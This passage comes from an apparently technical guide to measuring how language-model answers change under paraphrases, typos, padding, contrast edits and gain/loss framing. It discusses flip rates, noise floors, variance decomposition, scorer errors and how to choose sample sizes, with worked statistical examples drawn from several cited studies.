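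The researchers discarded, rather than repaired, any rewrite that either judge rejected on any of the four points. This left 262 rewrites, or 92 percent. They also read 50 paraphrases themselves and found no changes of meaning. Even if those 50 were a random sample, the true fault rate could plausibly be as high as about 6 percent.

They then ran four models on the accepted rewrites and compared how often each model put the person or animal first. For three of the models, this share changed by no more than 3 percentage points. For Jev 1.13, a model that returns choices instead of text, it fell from 78.6 to 73.0 percent. None of the changes was statistically significant, but the uncertainty was large. Jev's data are compatible with anything from a 22-point fall to a 10-point rise. The comparison also misses choices that flipped in opposite directions, because these cancel out in the overall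 share.

### What the check can miss

A model that misinterprets a question when rewriting it may make the same mistake when judging the rewrite. Suppose a question mentions a "biweekly" payment, meaning one every two weeks, and the paraphrasing model writes "twice a week". A judge that also interprets "biweekly" as twice a week will approve the rewrite.

Romanou and colleagues ran this risk because GPT-4o both wrote and judged their paraphrases. Three experts also rated the paraphrases, and about 98 percent of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers had mixed in some deliberately poor paraphrases, which is a good check on whether raters are paying attention. Li and colleagues used judges from different developers, which also reduces the risk, since Tan and colleagues found that different models rarely make the same consistent errors. But GLM 5.3 Flash was both a judge and one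 of the four tested models. If it mainly approved rewrites that it could easily interpret, its own results would look more stable than they should.

The equivalence check also doesn't measure difficulty. A paraphrasing model may turn "Which of these is not a non-metal?" into "Which of these is a metal?" The correct answer is the same, so the variant passes, but it lacks the double negative that made the question hard. A model may then do as well on the paraphrases as on the originals even though harder wording would confuse it.

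A tester can check whether the paraphrases differ from the base inputs in length, negations and rare words. It is better to also include paraphrases written by people. *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Sun, Shaib and Wallace, 2024) found that human-written rewordings of instructions consistently lowered performance.

### How much rewording matters

The October 2026 version of Brittlebench covers eight test sets. Six are multiple-choice: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, GPQA and LogiQA. The other two are HumanEval, which asks for code, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Romanou and colleagues tested two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its results may not apply to GPT-5 with more reasoning.

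On the original multiple-choice questions, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 78.6 percent and GPT-5 74.0 percent. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost under the most harmful change of each type.

| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and other changes to words | 6.49 | 9.32 |
| Padding | 1.87 | 0.77 |
| Added context | 1.56 | 4.75 |
| Paraphrase | 0.38 | 5.66 |

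The first type includes six changes and the others three each, so it had more chances to produce a large loss. Its most harmful change was typos for GPT-5 and runs of extra spaces for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 also lost 4.28 points to typos.

Paraphrasing had little effect on most models. Without worked examples in the prompt, the open-weight models lost at most 1.18 points, and two Llama 3.1 models gained about two to three points. The researchers point out that this may mean models tolerate paraphrases well, or that GPT-4o's paraphrases made the questions easier.

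GPT-5 is the exception, and its losses are hard to explain by wording alone. It lost at least 3.5 points under every change except padding, including 3.68 points when the only change was extra spaces around punctuation, which cost Claude Opus 4.5 just 0.19. Such similar losses from such different changes may have a common cause. The researchers ran each variant only once, so the results don't settle the question. (Their estimate that rewording accounts for up to half of the variance in correctness rests on the same single runs.)

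Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step helped only slightly, reducing its average loss across three changes to words from 2.79 to 2.38 points. More reasoning might still help GPT-5.

Padding hurt some open-weight models the most. Five quotation marks at each end of the prompt reduced Qwen-8B's accuracy from 78.5 to 62.0 percent and Llama 3.1-8B's from 43.5 to 21.9 percent. Combining changes usually lowered accuracy further, and some pairs of changes lowered Qwen-8B's MMLU score by up to about 45 points.

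The largest losses were on HumanEval, where changes to words reduced Qwen-32B's success rate from 37.2 to 0.9 percent. The model copied the altered words into its programs, for example writing "numbe r" for the variable "number", so the programs no longer ran. It isn't clear that these variants passed a proper equivalence check. A space inside a name changes the meaning of code, and the check covered only six of the eight test sets, apparently the multiple-choice ones.

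A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63 percent of cases. The two commercial models were not part of this comparison. A different ranking need not mean much, since it is enough for two neighbours to swap places. To measure the size of the difference, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks before and after the change. If the order stays the same, ρ is 1. If two neighbours among six models swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. If three separate pairs of neighbours swap, ρ is 0.83. When the prompts had no worked examples, most changes gave an average ρ between 0.80 and 0.91, about the same as swapping two or three pairs. Padding with quotation marks (0.67) or blank lines (0.63) disturbed the order more.

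### Edits that should change the answer

Changing one word can also reverse the correct answer. For the prompt "All the passengers got off. Is any passenger still on the bus?", the answer is no, but changing "all" to "most" makes it yes. A contrast set is a base input together with small edits of this kind. Besides swapping quantifiers, the tester can add or remove a negation or replace a key term.

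CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced along with invariance and directional tests, is a framework that developers use to test particular language skills, such as handling negation. It fills in templates such as "The [food] was not [good]" to generate many examples. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) object in *FLUKE* that templates limit the variety of the edits, and that developers have to design their own tests, so they may miss weaknesses they did not expect.

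*Small Edits, Big Consequences* examines such edits on 50 problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. The researchers deleted words, replaced a decisive word (such as "max" with "min") or replaced an ordinary term with an obscure technical one, applying up to ten successive edits of the same kind to each problem. Six models wrote 11,853 solutions to the edited problems, and the researchers ran every solution on the tests for the original problem. If "max" has become "min", a model that follows the edited wording should write a program that fails these tests.

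After the decisive word had changed, 46 percent of the solutions still passed the original tests, partly because a descriptive function name can reveal the original task. When the researchers replaced the function name with the neutral name "solved", the share fell to 34 percent. For obscure terms, 56 percent passed with the original name and 46 percent without it.

The other 54 percent of solutions did not necessarily solve the new problem, because a solution can also simply be wrong. The models failed about 8 to 15 percent of the problems even before any edit. A pass is not always a fault either, because Claude Sonnet 4 chose the replacement words and the new problem may sometimes have the same solution as the old one. In one problem about counting the space-separated segments of a text, "characters" became "phonemes" (the sounds of a language). The models still split the text at the spaces,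 which seems a reasonable reading of an odd request.

The paper's description of its word-deletion test seems inconsistent. It reports that 85 percent of solutions passed after 90 percent of the prompt was deleted, but it also describes deleting 10 percent of the remaining tokens at each of ten steps, which would leave about 35 percent of the text (0.9¹⁰).

### Finding the new correct answer

Otmakhova and colleagues avoid some of these problems by determining the correct answer again after each edit. They apply 17 kinds of edit, including misspellings, negation and Singaporean English, to six tasks, with about 100 variants for each combination of edit and task. GPT-4o writes the variants, and a program discards any with more changed characters than expected.

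For the four classification tasks, paid annotators checked the variants in two stages. They first judged whether the edit was the intended kind and the text was still fluent. Between 50 and 93 percent of the variants passed this stage, depending on the edit. The annotators then labelled each variant without knowing the original label, and the researchers discarded any variant the annotators couldn't decide how to label.

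The second stage matters because the kind of edit does not determine whether the correct answer should change. In film reviews, adding a negation changed the label in only 53 percent of cases. A "not" in a minor clause can leave the overall opinion unchanged. A tester who expected every negation to reverse the answer would have counted many correct answers as over-stability.

For mathematics problems and written instructions, the researchers checked the answers themselves. One problem describes a class of 12 boys and 12 girls in which a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on the school team, and asks how many students are not. The edited version says that these students are *not* on the team, which changes the answer from 17 to 7, so the researchers kept the variant with the new answer. In another problem, "blue birds" became "sprat birds", with "sprat" as a made-up word. This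 made it impossible to tell how many birds were blue, so they discarded that variant.

They score a model with

U = (100 / N) · Σ |mᵢ − oᵢ|

where N is the number of pairs, oᵢ is 1 if the model is right on base input i and 0 if it is wrong, and mᵢ is the same for the variant. If ten of 100 items go from right to wrong and ten others from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same but U is 20. Because the score compares each answer with the correct one for that version, it works whether the answer should stay or change. It misses a change from one wrong answer to another.

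The table shows U, averaged over the tested models, for four of the tasks.

| Task | Misspelling | Negation | All edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving school mathematics problems | 0.8 | 12.8 | 2.9 |
| Following written instructions | 5.8 | 23.2 | 10.5 |
| Deciding whom a pronoun refers to | 5.5 | 24.4 | 11.1 |
| Finding names in a text | 5.0 | 7.4 | 8.4 |

Negation was among the hardest edits for every task except finding names, where it rarely matters. GPT-5 scored 7 on the negated mathematics problems and 23 on the negated instructions. Larger models did not handle negation much better. On mathematics problems, going from the smallest to the largest Llama 3.1 model reduced U from 10 to 2 for misspellings, but only from 22 to 18 for negation. With about 100 variants per edit, differences of a few points for a single model may be due to chance.

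Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that natural changes, such as a new style or sentence structure, usually do more harm than corrupted spelling. This seems to contradict Brittlebench, where typos did far more damage than paraphrases. But Otmakhova and colleagues misspell very little of the text, whereas Romanou and colleagues misspell about half the words. The natural changes in Otmakhova's study also include edits that change the correct answer, which paraphrases should not do.

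### Combining both kinds of edit

Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, half with the answer "yes". For each question, the tester writes one paraphrase that keeps the correct answer and one edit that reverses it. The table shows how four imaginary models would do.

| Model | Keeps its answer on the paraphrase | Changes its answer on the reversing edit | Right on all three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
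| Always says "yes" | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Reverses its answer after any edit | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Understands every version | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first model, like the classifier that always returns "cat", gets a perfect score if the test contains only paraphrases. Averaging the first two columns doesn't solve this, because the first three models would all score 50 percent. The tester should report the two columns separately, along with the share of questions the model gets right in all three versions.

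The edits also have to be chosen so that a model can't pass them all by following a simple rule. In one ProtectionBench scenario, a healthy cat jumps onto a thick carpet while a porcelain cup falls towards a tiled floor. Li and colleagues wrote a reversed version, in which the cat falls from a high balcony and the cup lands in a padded box, and a neutral version, in which a rubber ball replaces the cat. On sets of ten reversed and ten neutral prompts, every model chose the side facing the greater damage at least 85 percent of the time. But a model that always saved living things first, and otherwise the more fragile object, would pass both sets. It would fail only on the original scenarios, where Jev 1.13 chose the person or animal in 79 percent of its answers.

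The paraphrase and the reversing edit should also change about the same amount of text. If every paraphrase rewrites the whole question and every reversing edit changes one word, a model could do well by responding to how much of the text changed. A tester can avoid this by replacing "largest" with "biggest" in the paraphrase and with "smallest" in the reversing edit.

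## Separating instability from chance and scoring errors

A paraphrase may get a different answer for reasons other than its wording. The repeat baseline shows how often answers change by chance, and comparing the scorer with human judges shows how often it is wrong.

### Repeating the identical prompt

Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, collected 719 hypotheses from 127 published articles on marketing and management. They asked ChatGPT whether each was true or false, repeated the identical prompt ten times, and compared the answers with the articles' findings.

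In 2025, Cicek and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini about each hypothesis ten times. It was right all ten times for 72.9 percent of the hypotheses and wrong all ten times for 13.9 percent, so its answer never changed for 86.8 percent and changed at least once for the other 13.2 percent. They emphasise that more than a quarter of the hypotheses got at least one wrong answer, but about half of these got the same wrong answer every time. Those are stable errors, like the self-consistent ones that Tan and colleagues studied.

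The 13.2 percent figure depends on the number of runs, because an eleventh run could reveal another change. The chance that two runs disagree doesn't have this problem. If a model is right in five of ten runs, 25 of the 45 possible pairs of runs disagree (56 percent), compared with 9 pairs (20 percent) if it is right in nine. The published breakdown of the scores implies that two runs picked at random would disagree on about 3 to 7 percent of the 719 hypotheses.

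This is the repeat baseline for a test that runs each base input and each variant once. If a paraphrase flipped 5 percent of GPT-5 mini's answers to these hypotheses, the wording might have had no effect. Accuracy also ranged from about 78 to 81 percent across the ten identical runs.

### The flip rate for text

For text, as for images, the flip rate is the share of items with a changed answer. When the model samples its answers, the tester should subtract the average repeat baseline of the two inputs:

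excess flip rate = flip rate − (repeat baseline of base input + repeat baseline of variant) / 2

Suppose a model asked for the largest planet answers "Jupiter" 90 percent of the time and "Saturn" 10 percent. Two runs of this question disagree with probability 2 · 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.18. On a paraphrase, the model answers "Jupiter" 60 percent of the time and "Saturn" 40 percent, so two runs disagree with probability 0.48. A run of the original and a run of the paraphrase disagree with probability 0.9 · 0.4 + 0.1 · 0.6 = 0.42. The excess flip rate is this probability minus the average of the other two, or 0.42 − 0.33 = 0.09.

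Subtracting only the base input's baseline can mislead. If the two wordings swapped roles, the result would be 0.42 − 0.48 = −0.06, which is negative even though the paraphrase clearly changed the model's behaviour. The excess is also only 9 percentage points, while the probability of "Jupiter" fell by 30. The tester should therefore report how much each answer's frequency changed as well.

At temperature zero, a model usually gives the same answer when a prompt is repeated, though some commercial services still return slightly different outputs. But if two answers are almost equally likely, a trivial edit can change which one the model gives. Testers can measure how often this happens by including a control variant that differs from the original prompt only by an extra space.

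### How large a gap chance can produce

Repeated runs also let a tester compare how often the model is right on each item before and after a change. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of answering a question correctly, and the tester runs the identical prompt 20 times, then another 20 times. The variance of the share of correct answers in one set is 0.5 · 0.5 / 20 = 0.0125. The difference between the two sets has twice that variance, 0.025, and so a standard deviation of 0.158. For a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the average absolute difference is about 0.8 standard deviations:

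0.8 · 0.158 = 0.126

The average gap on the question is therefore 12.5 percentage points, even though nothing changed. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, the average gap is about 8 points, and if it is always right, the gap is zero. Halving the average gap takes four times as many runs.

Chance produces even larger apparent losses when the tester picks out the most affected questions. If a model had a 50 percent chance of answering each question correctly, its accuracy on the 10 percent of questions with the largest losses would appear to fall by about 28 points between two identical conditions.

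### Instability and worst-tail degradation

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) built a test that accounts for this noise. They measured how irrelevant text before a question affects the answer, using ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each. The contexts were made-up words of three to eight random letters, so they contained no information about the questions.

The questions came from two multiple-choice test sets, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and two open-answer sets, Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA. The researchers sampled 500 questions from each set except GPQA, which supplied 190. They ran each question 20 times without a context and twice with each of the ten contexts, so both conditions had 20 runs. Each 500-question set therefore produced 20,000 answers per model.

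For question i, let Δᵢ be the share of correct answers with a context minus the share without one. If there are N questions, Instability (INS) is the average size of the change, whatever its direction:

INS = (1 / N) · Σ |Δᵢ|

Worst-tail Degradation (WTD) is the average loss among the 10 percent of questions with the largest losses. Suppose ten questions change by −60, −10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, +20 and +50 points. Average accuracy stays the same because the gains and losses each total 70 points. INS is 140 / 10 = 14 points, and WTD is 60 points because the worst 10 percent is the one question that lost 60 points.

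Chance inflates both INS and WTD. Taking absolute values prevents random gains and losses from cancelling out, and WTD selects the questions that had the worst luck. Zhang and colleagues estimate this inflation with a bootstrap, which draws new samples from existing data. For each question, they use only the 20 runs without a context and randomly draw eleven sets from them, treating one set as runs without a context and the other ten as runs with one. Any difference between the sets is due to chance because all the runs come from the same condition. They calculate INS and WTD for these sets, repeat the procedure 1,000 times, and subtract the averages from the measured values.

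The table shows the results for three models on MMLU-Pro, in percentage points.

| Model | Change in accuracy | INS measured | INS noise floor | INS adjusted | WTD measured | WTD noise floor | WTD adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 20.6 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 36.8 | 10.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 8.1 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 29.9 | 14.0 | 15.9 |

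About half of GPT-5.5's measured instability is noise, and the rest is real. Across the four test sets, its accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points, but its adjusted INS reached 4.9 percent and its adjusted WTD reached 12.2 percent.

Across all eight models, the highest adjusted INS was 13.6 percent, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GPQA. Accuracy also rose by 8.5 points in that case, so the instability was visible in the average too. The highest adjusted WTD was 53.2 percent, for Mistral-Large-3 on GPQA, where average accuracy fell by only 3 points. This WTD figure is imprecise because the worst tenth of the set is only 19 questions.

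Subtracting the noise floor is only an approximate correction, and it tends to remove too much. Chance creates a gap where there was none, but if a question really loses 60 points, chance is as likely to reduce the measured loss as to increase it. Zhang and colleagues also used half of the runs to find the worst tenth of the questions and the other half to measure the losses on those questions. This gave a higher WTD than subtracting the floor in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and test set.

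Most of the models ran without reasoning, and the rest used their lowest reasoning setting. When GPT-4.1 had to reason step by step, its adjusted INS on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 percent, and its WTD fell from 19.7 to 6.4 percent.

### Which questions are affected

The affected questions differ from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' per-question changes was 0.00. Zhang and colleagues also listed the 10 percent of questions on which each model degraded most. For each pair of models, they divided the number of questions on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.09, compared with about 0.05 for random lists.

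Noisy measurements also lower correlations, so the researchers checked how well each model's changes in one half of the runs correlated with those in the other half. On MMLU-Pro, these correlations were between 0.60 and 0.87. The researchers calculate that, with measurements this reliable, a true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have shown up as at least 0.22. A tester therefore can't assume that questions that are fragile for one model will be fragile for another.

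Noise can also make a correlation look stronger when both measures use the same runs, because the same chance results affect both. GPT-5.4's answers seemed to change the most with an added context on questions where they already varied without one. The raw correlation was 0.66 when both measures used the same runs, but it fell to 0.21 when the researchers used separate runs for each.

### Splitting the variance

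Romanou and colleagues provide a formula for separating the difficulty of the items from the effect of the wording. Let Y be 1 if the model is right on an item with a given wording and 0 if it is wrong. Then

Var(Y) = Var(success rate per item) + average of the variance within each item

An item's success rate is the share of its wordings that the model answers correctly. Variation in success rate between items is large when some items are much harder than others, while variation within items is large when the model is right on some wordings of an item and wrong on others.

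Suppose a test has four items with ten wordings each, and the model's success rates are 1, 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The overall rate is 0.5, so the total variance is 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25. It splits as follows:

- The success rates differ from their average by 0.5, −0.5, 0.1 and −0.1. The item part is the average of the squares, (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.13.
- The variance within an item with success rate p is p(1 − p), which gives 0, 0, 0.24 and 0.24. The prompt part is the average, 0.12.

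The prompt part is 0.12 / 0.25 = 48 percent of the total. Romanou and colleagues call this share brittleness.

But if the tester runs each wording only once, the prompt part also contains random variation. The table shows three possible explanations for the third item's success rate of 0.6.

| Chance of a right answer | Variance due to wording | Variance due to chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% on six wordings, 0% on four | 0.24 | 0 |
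| 80% on five wordings, 40% on five | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 60% on every wording | 0 | 0.24 |

In all three cases, a tester who runs each wording once can get six right answers and four wrong ones, and would then attribute the full 0.24 to the wording. The prompt part is therefore an upper bound on the wording's true effect, as Romanou and colleagues acknowledge about their own results.

To separate the effect of wording from chance, the tester has to run each wording at least twice. If a behaviour occurs with probability p on each run, two runs of the same wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The variance due to chance is p(1 − p), which is half the disagreement rate. If the runs disagree 10 percent of the time, the variance due to chance is 0.05.

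The brittleness share can also rise when a model becomes more stable. Suppose a better model has success rates of 1, 1, 1 and 0.6 on the same items. One item is unstable instead of two, and the prompt part falls from 0.12 to 0.06. But the item part falls even more, to 0.03, so the share rises from 48 to 67 percent. Testers should report the prompt part along with the share.

### A test for free text

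The methods above need answers that a scorer can mark as right or wrong, or at least as the same or different. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a test that compares longer answers directly. It has five steps:

1. Sample k answers to the base input and k answers to the variant.
2. Use an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Calculate the similarity of any two answers from their lists.
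3. Collect the similarities between pairs of answers to the base input. These show how much the answers vary anyway. Then collect the similarities between each answer to the base input and each answer to the variant.
4. Calculate how far the two collections of similarities differ. This is the effect size, for which the researchers use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence.
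5. Pool all 2k answers, split them at random into two groups of k, and calculate the effect size again. Repeat this many times.

If the variant had no effect, the real split should look like any random split. The p-value is roughly the share of random splits with an effect size at least as large as the real one:

p = (1 + number of such splits) / (1 + number of random splits)

The test shuffles the answers rather than the similarities because one unusual answer affects every similarity calculated from it. Shuffling also requires no new answers. But with only three answers to each of the two inputs, there are just 20 ways to split the six answers into two groups of three, so the p-value can't be below 0.05.

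A small p-value means the variant probably changed the answers in a way the embedding model can detect. A large p-value doesn't show that the answers are equivalent, because the sample may be too small or the embedding model may miss a difference such as a changed dose.

Rauba and colleagues tried the test on a healthcare question. They told each model to play one of four medical roles, which shouldn't change the answer much, or one of four other roles, such as a comedian or a child. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the eight tests with medical roles showed a significant change, while five of the eight with other roles did. For seven smaller models, seven of the 28 tests with medical roles and six of the 28 with other roles were significant. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 28 tests, so some of the smaller models probably did react to the medical roles.

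Running many tests makes false alarms more likely. With a threshold of 0.05 and eight independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 percent. A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00625 here.

The choice of embedding model can also change whether an effect is significant. With the embedding model the researchers used in most experiments, none of the four medical roles had a significant effect. With three other embedding models, all four did, although the effect sizes were only between 0.02 and 0.09. The child role still had the largest effect with all four embedding models.

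A tester should therefore choose the embedding model before the test and try it on variants with known effects. Rauba and colleagues do something similar when they compare language models. In some tests they change a patient's name, which shouldn't affect the medical advice. In others they change the patient's cholesterol level or diabetes status, which should. The share of name changes that give a significant result is the false alarm rate, and the share of medical changes that do is the detection rate.

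### Scorers that misread correct answers

Scoring errors can create flips even when the model's answers never change in substance. If a scorer misjudges 3 percent of answers at random, it will judge a perfectly stable model's answers to the base input and the variant differently in 2 · 0.03 · 0.97 = 5.8 percent of cases.

If the scorer judges each run separately, the repeat baseline includes random errors like these, but it never includes errors that depend on the wording. If a paraphrase leads the model to write "fifty" instead of "50" and the scorer accepts only digits, every repeat of the paraphrase gets the same wrong mark. More repeats would only make the tester more confident that the paraphrase had lowered accuracy.

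Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found that scoring errors explain much of the sensitivity reported in earlier studies. They tested seven models on six test sets with 12 prompt templates. The templates for multiple-choice questions differed in their instructions, option labels and requested answer format. They scored the answers both with the usual fixed rules and with a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which saw the question, the correct answer and the tested model's response.

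For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options instead of reading its written answer. This is probably unreliable when the requested format changes. For example, one requested format is "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction starts with "I", so the probability of a bare letter at that point is weak evidence of its choice.

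With this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 25 to 90 percent depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points with the model judge.

The ranking of the models also became more stable. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates for the same four open-weight models.

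| Test set | Rigid scorer | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

With only four models, swapping two that are next to each other in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. The value for ARC-Challenge therefore means most pairs of templates gave the same or nearly the same ranking. On GPQA Diamond, the ranking still changed considerably when the judge scored the answers, so rigid scoring explains only part of the instability there.

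A scorer can work well without being a language model. For MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the fixed rules included a program that recognises equivalent expressions. The rank correlation was 0.96 with both this program and the judge. By contrast, the rule for NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets only half the points when the reference answer is "50 years".

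A tester also has to decide whether a wrong format is a fault. A person reading the answer can accept "Jupiter" in place of "B", but a program that expects a single letter may fail. The tester can record each answer as right, wrong or unreadable, and report changes in format separately from changes in content.

Model judges need testing too. Hua and colleagues compared theirs with the majority verdict of three people and found strong agreement, with a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. On NarrativeQA the kappa was only 0.67, but the three people agreed with each other about as poorly there. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends also testing the judge's stability. It adds typos, line breaks and synonyms to the judge's prompt, and treats large changes in the scores as a sign that the judge is unreliable.

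### Stable averages and unstable questions

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of how researchers score answers. Their human check supports this for average accuracy, but supports it much less for individual questions.

For each of the six test sets, the three people judged one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. On 73 percent of the 300 questions, the model was either right under every template or wrong under every template. The share of these stable questions was 88 percent on SimpleQA but only 52 percent on GPQA Diamond.

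Neither sampling nor rigid scoring explains these changes, since the models always picked the most likely token and people judged the answers. Human error may account for a few changes, particularly on NarrativeQA, but on GPQA Diamond the human judges agreed well with each other and with the model judge.

The averages stay stable because most of the gains and losses cancel out. In the human check, 14 percent of ARC-Challenge questions were unstable for Gemma-2. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 140 of them unstable, and each unstable question has an independent 50 percent chance of a right answer under any template. The number of right answers then has a standard deviation of √(140 · 0.25) = 5.9, or 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. This is close to the 0.5 points that Hua and colleagues measured for Gemma-2 with the model judge.

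So we should expect a stable average even if the result on one question in seven changes with the template. The average may be enough for someone comparing two models on a large test set, but its stability offers little reassurance to someone who asks a single medical question.

### Choosing the numbers of items, variants and repeats

The number of items determines how precisely a tester can estimate the flip rate. If the flip rate is f and there are n independent items, the 95 percent margin of error is approximately

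1.96 · √( f(1 − f) / n )

A flip rate of 10 percent has a margin of error of ±5.9 points with 100 items, ±2.9 with 400 and ±1.5 with 1,600. The 52 percent figure for GPQA Diamond comes from 50 questions, so its margin of error is about ±14 points.

Extra variants don't replace extra questions. Twelve templates for 50 questions produce 600 answers, but if those 50 questions happen to be unusually fragile, the test will overstate the model's instability. To calculate a margin of error, the tester can use a bootstrap that resamples whole questions, each with all its variants and runs, as Zhang and colleagues did.

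The number of variants should depend on how much their effects differ. On ARC-Challenge, Hua and colleagues got closely matching results with 12 templates and with more than 100. A tester who wants the average effect of paraphrasing needs fewer variants than one looking for the most harmful paraphrase, because any additional paraphrase could be more harmful than those already tested.

Repeats matter most for conclusions about single items or single wordings. For average accuracy, random changes largely cancel out over many items, so it is better to test more items than to repeat each one. The table shows three ways to use 12,000 answers.

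| Aim | Items | Runs of the base input | Variants | Runs of each variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the average effect on accuracy | 2,000 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Separate the effects of items, wording and chance | 600 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Find the items that lose the most | 300 | 20 | 10 | 2 |

The third design can't show which of the ten variants caused a loss, because two runs are too few to judge any one variant. The tester should also rerun the 30 or so worst items and report only the new results for them, since some will have scored badly by chance.

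In the free-text test, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many answers per input, according to Rauba and colleagues' approximation. Testing eight variants instead of one takes about 63 percent more answers per input if the tester applies a Bonferroni correction and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect.

To help choose the number of repeats, the tester can first run a small pilot with 50 base inputs, ten times each, and count how many inputs get different answers across runs. If nearly all inputs get the same answer every time, a few repeats are enough for the main test. If a third get varying answers, the tester needs more repeats and should estimate the noise floor from the pilot before deciding which effects the test can detect.

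## Reframing questions about choices, values and safety

Good advice about a choice often depends on who asks, unlike the answer to "Which planet is the largest?" When a user asks whether to put savings into a friend's startup, a good answer depends on how much the user can afford to lose, and sensible advisers may disagree even when they know the amount. A stability test doesn't need a correct answer, but it needs two questions that call for the same advice. Such pairs are harder to write than two questions about planets, because a small change in how someone presents a choice can justify different advice.

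### Deciding in advance what may change

The tester can compare the base input with the variant and list everything a careful adviser would learn from only one of them. These differences may concern the world, the user, or what the user will do with the answer. If the list is empty, the advice should stay the same. Otherwise, the tester writes down which parts of the answer each difference could reasonably affect, and in which direction. The rest of the answer should stay the same.

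| Reframing | What an adviser learns from it | What should stay | What may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain or loss wording | Nothing, if the probabilities match | The recommendation and the stated risk | The choice of words |
| The user's opinion | What the user believes, and sometimes what they have seen | Statements of fact | Which objections the answer discusses |
| A hypothetical setting | Perhaps that nobody will act on the answer | Statements of fact, and refusals to give instructions that would work in reality | Advice that matters only within the story |
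| An existing or a proposed policy | Whether following the advice means making a change | The estimate of benefits and harms | The recommendation, if the case is close |

Reframing a question should sometimes affect parts of the same answer differently, so the scorer has to record those parts separately. If a user mentions distrusting nuclear power, the model may reasonably say more about accidents, but the number of deaths it reports for past accidents should not change.

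People may disagree about an entry in the last column. The tester can often settle the disagreement by adding the same sentence to both versions, such as "Introducing or repealing the policy would cost nothing." If no sentence would settle it, the tester should report how much the answers changed without calling the change a fault.

### A gain–loss pair with equal probabilities

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user considering investing $8,000 of $20,000 in savings in a friend's startup. The user mentions a 60 percent chance of a positive financial outcome in the gain version, and a 40 percent chance of not getting one in the loss version.

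Let p be the probability of a positive outcome. The gain version gives p = 0.6. The loss version gives 1 − p = 0.4, so p is again 0.6. Suppose that success would double the $8,000 and failure would lose all of it. The average result is then the same for both versions:

gain version: 0.6 · 8,000 − 0.4 · 8,000 = +1,600

loss version: (1 − 0.4) · 8,000 − 0.4 · 8,000 = +1,600

The same person should get the same recommendation from both versions, but that recommendation can be "no" even when the average is positive. Someone who needs the savings for next year's rent should probably decline, while someone with a secure income might accept.

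Such a pair is easy to get wrong. If the loss version mentioned a 40 percent chance of losing the money, the two versions would no longer match, because a startup that only returns the $8,000 neither loses the money nor produces a positive outcome.

Even a matching pair may not be fully equivalent, because a user who chooses to mention the chance of failure may be more worried than one who mentions the chance of success. An adviser could take this as a sign of how much risk the user wants. A tester can reduce this problem by attributing the wording in both versions to another source, such as a form the user has copied.

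### Gain and loss wording in seven models

Zhang and colleagues built 240 scenarios of this kind, 60 each from healthcare, finance, education and careers, and law and consumer rights. They selected and revised these from 288 candidates proposed by GPT-5. Fixed templates then produced a gain, a loss and a neutral version of each scenario at each of four chances of a good outcome (20, 40, 60 and 80 percent), giving 2,880 prompts. Two people checked that the gain and loss versions described the same decision and that their probabilities matched.

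Seven models answered the prompts at temperature zero. They had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rate the risk of the proposed action from 1 to 5. The researchers compared 6,644 groups, each containing one model's valid answers to all three versions of a scenario at one probability. The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4 percent of the groups.

| Change from the gain to the loss version | Groups |
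|---|---|
| "Uncertain" to "no" | 1,301 |
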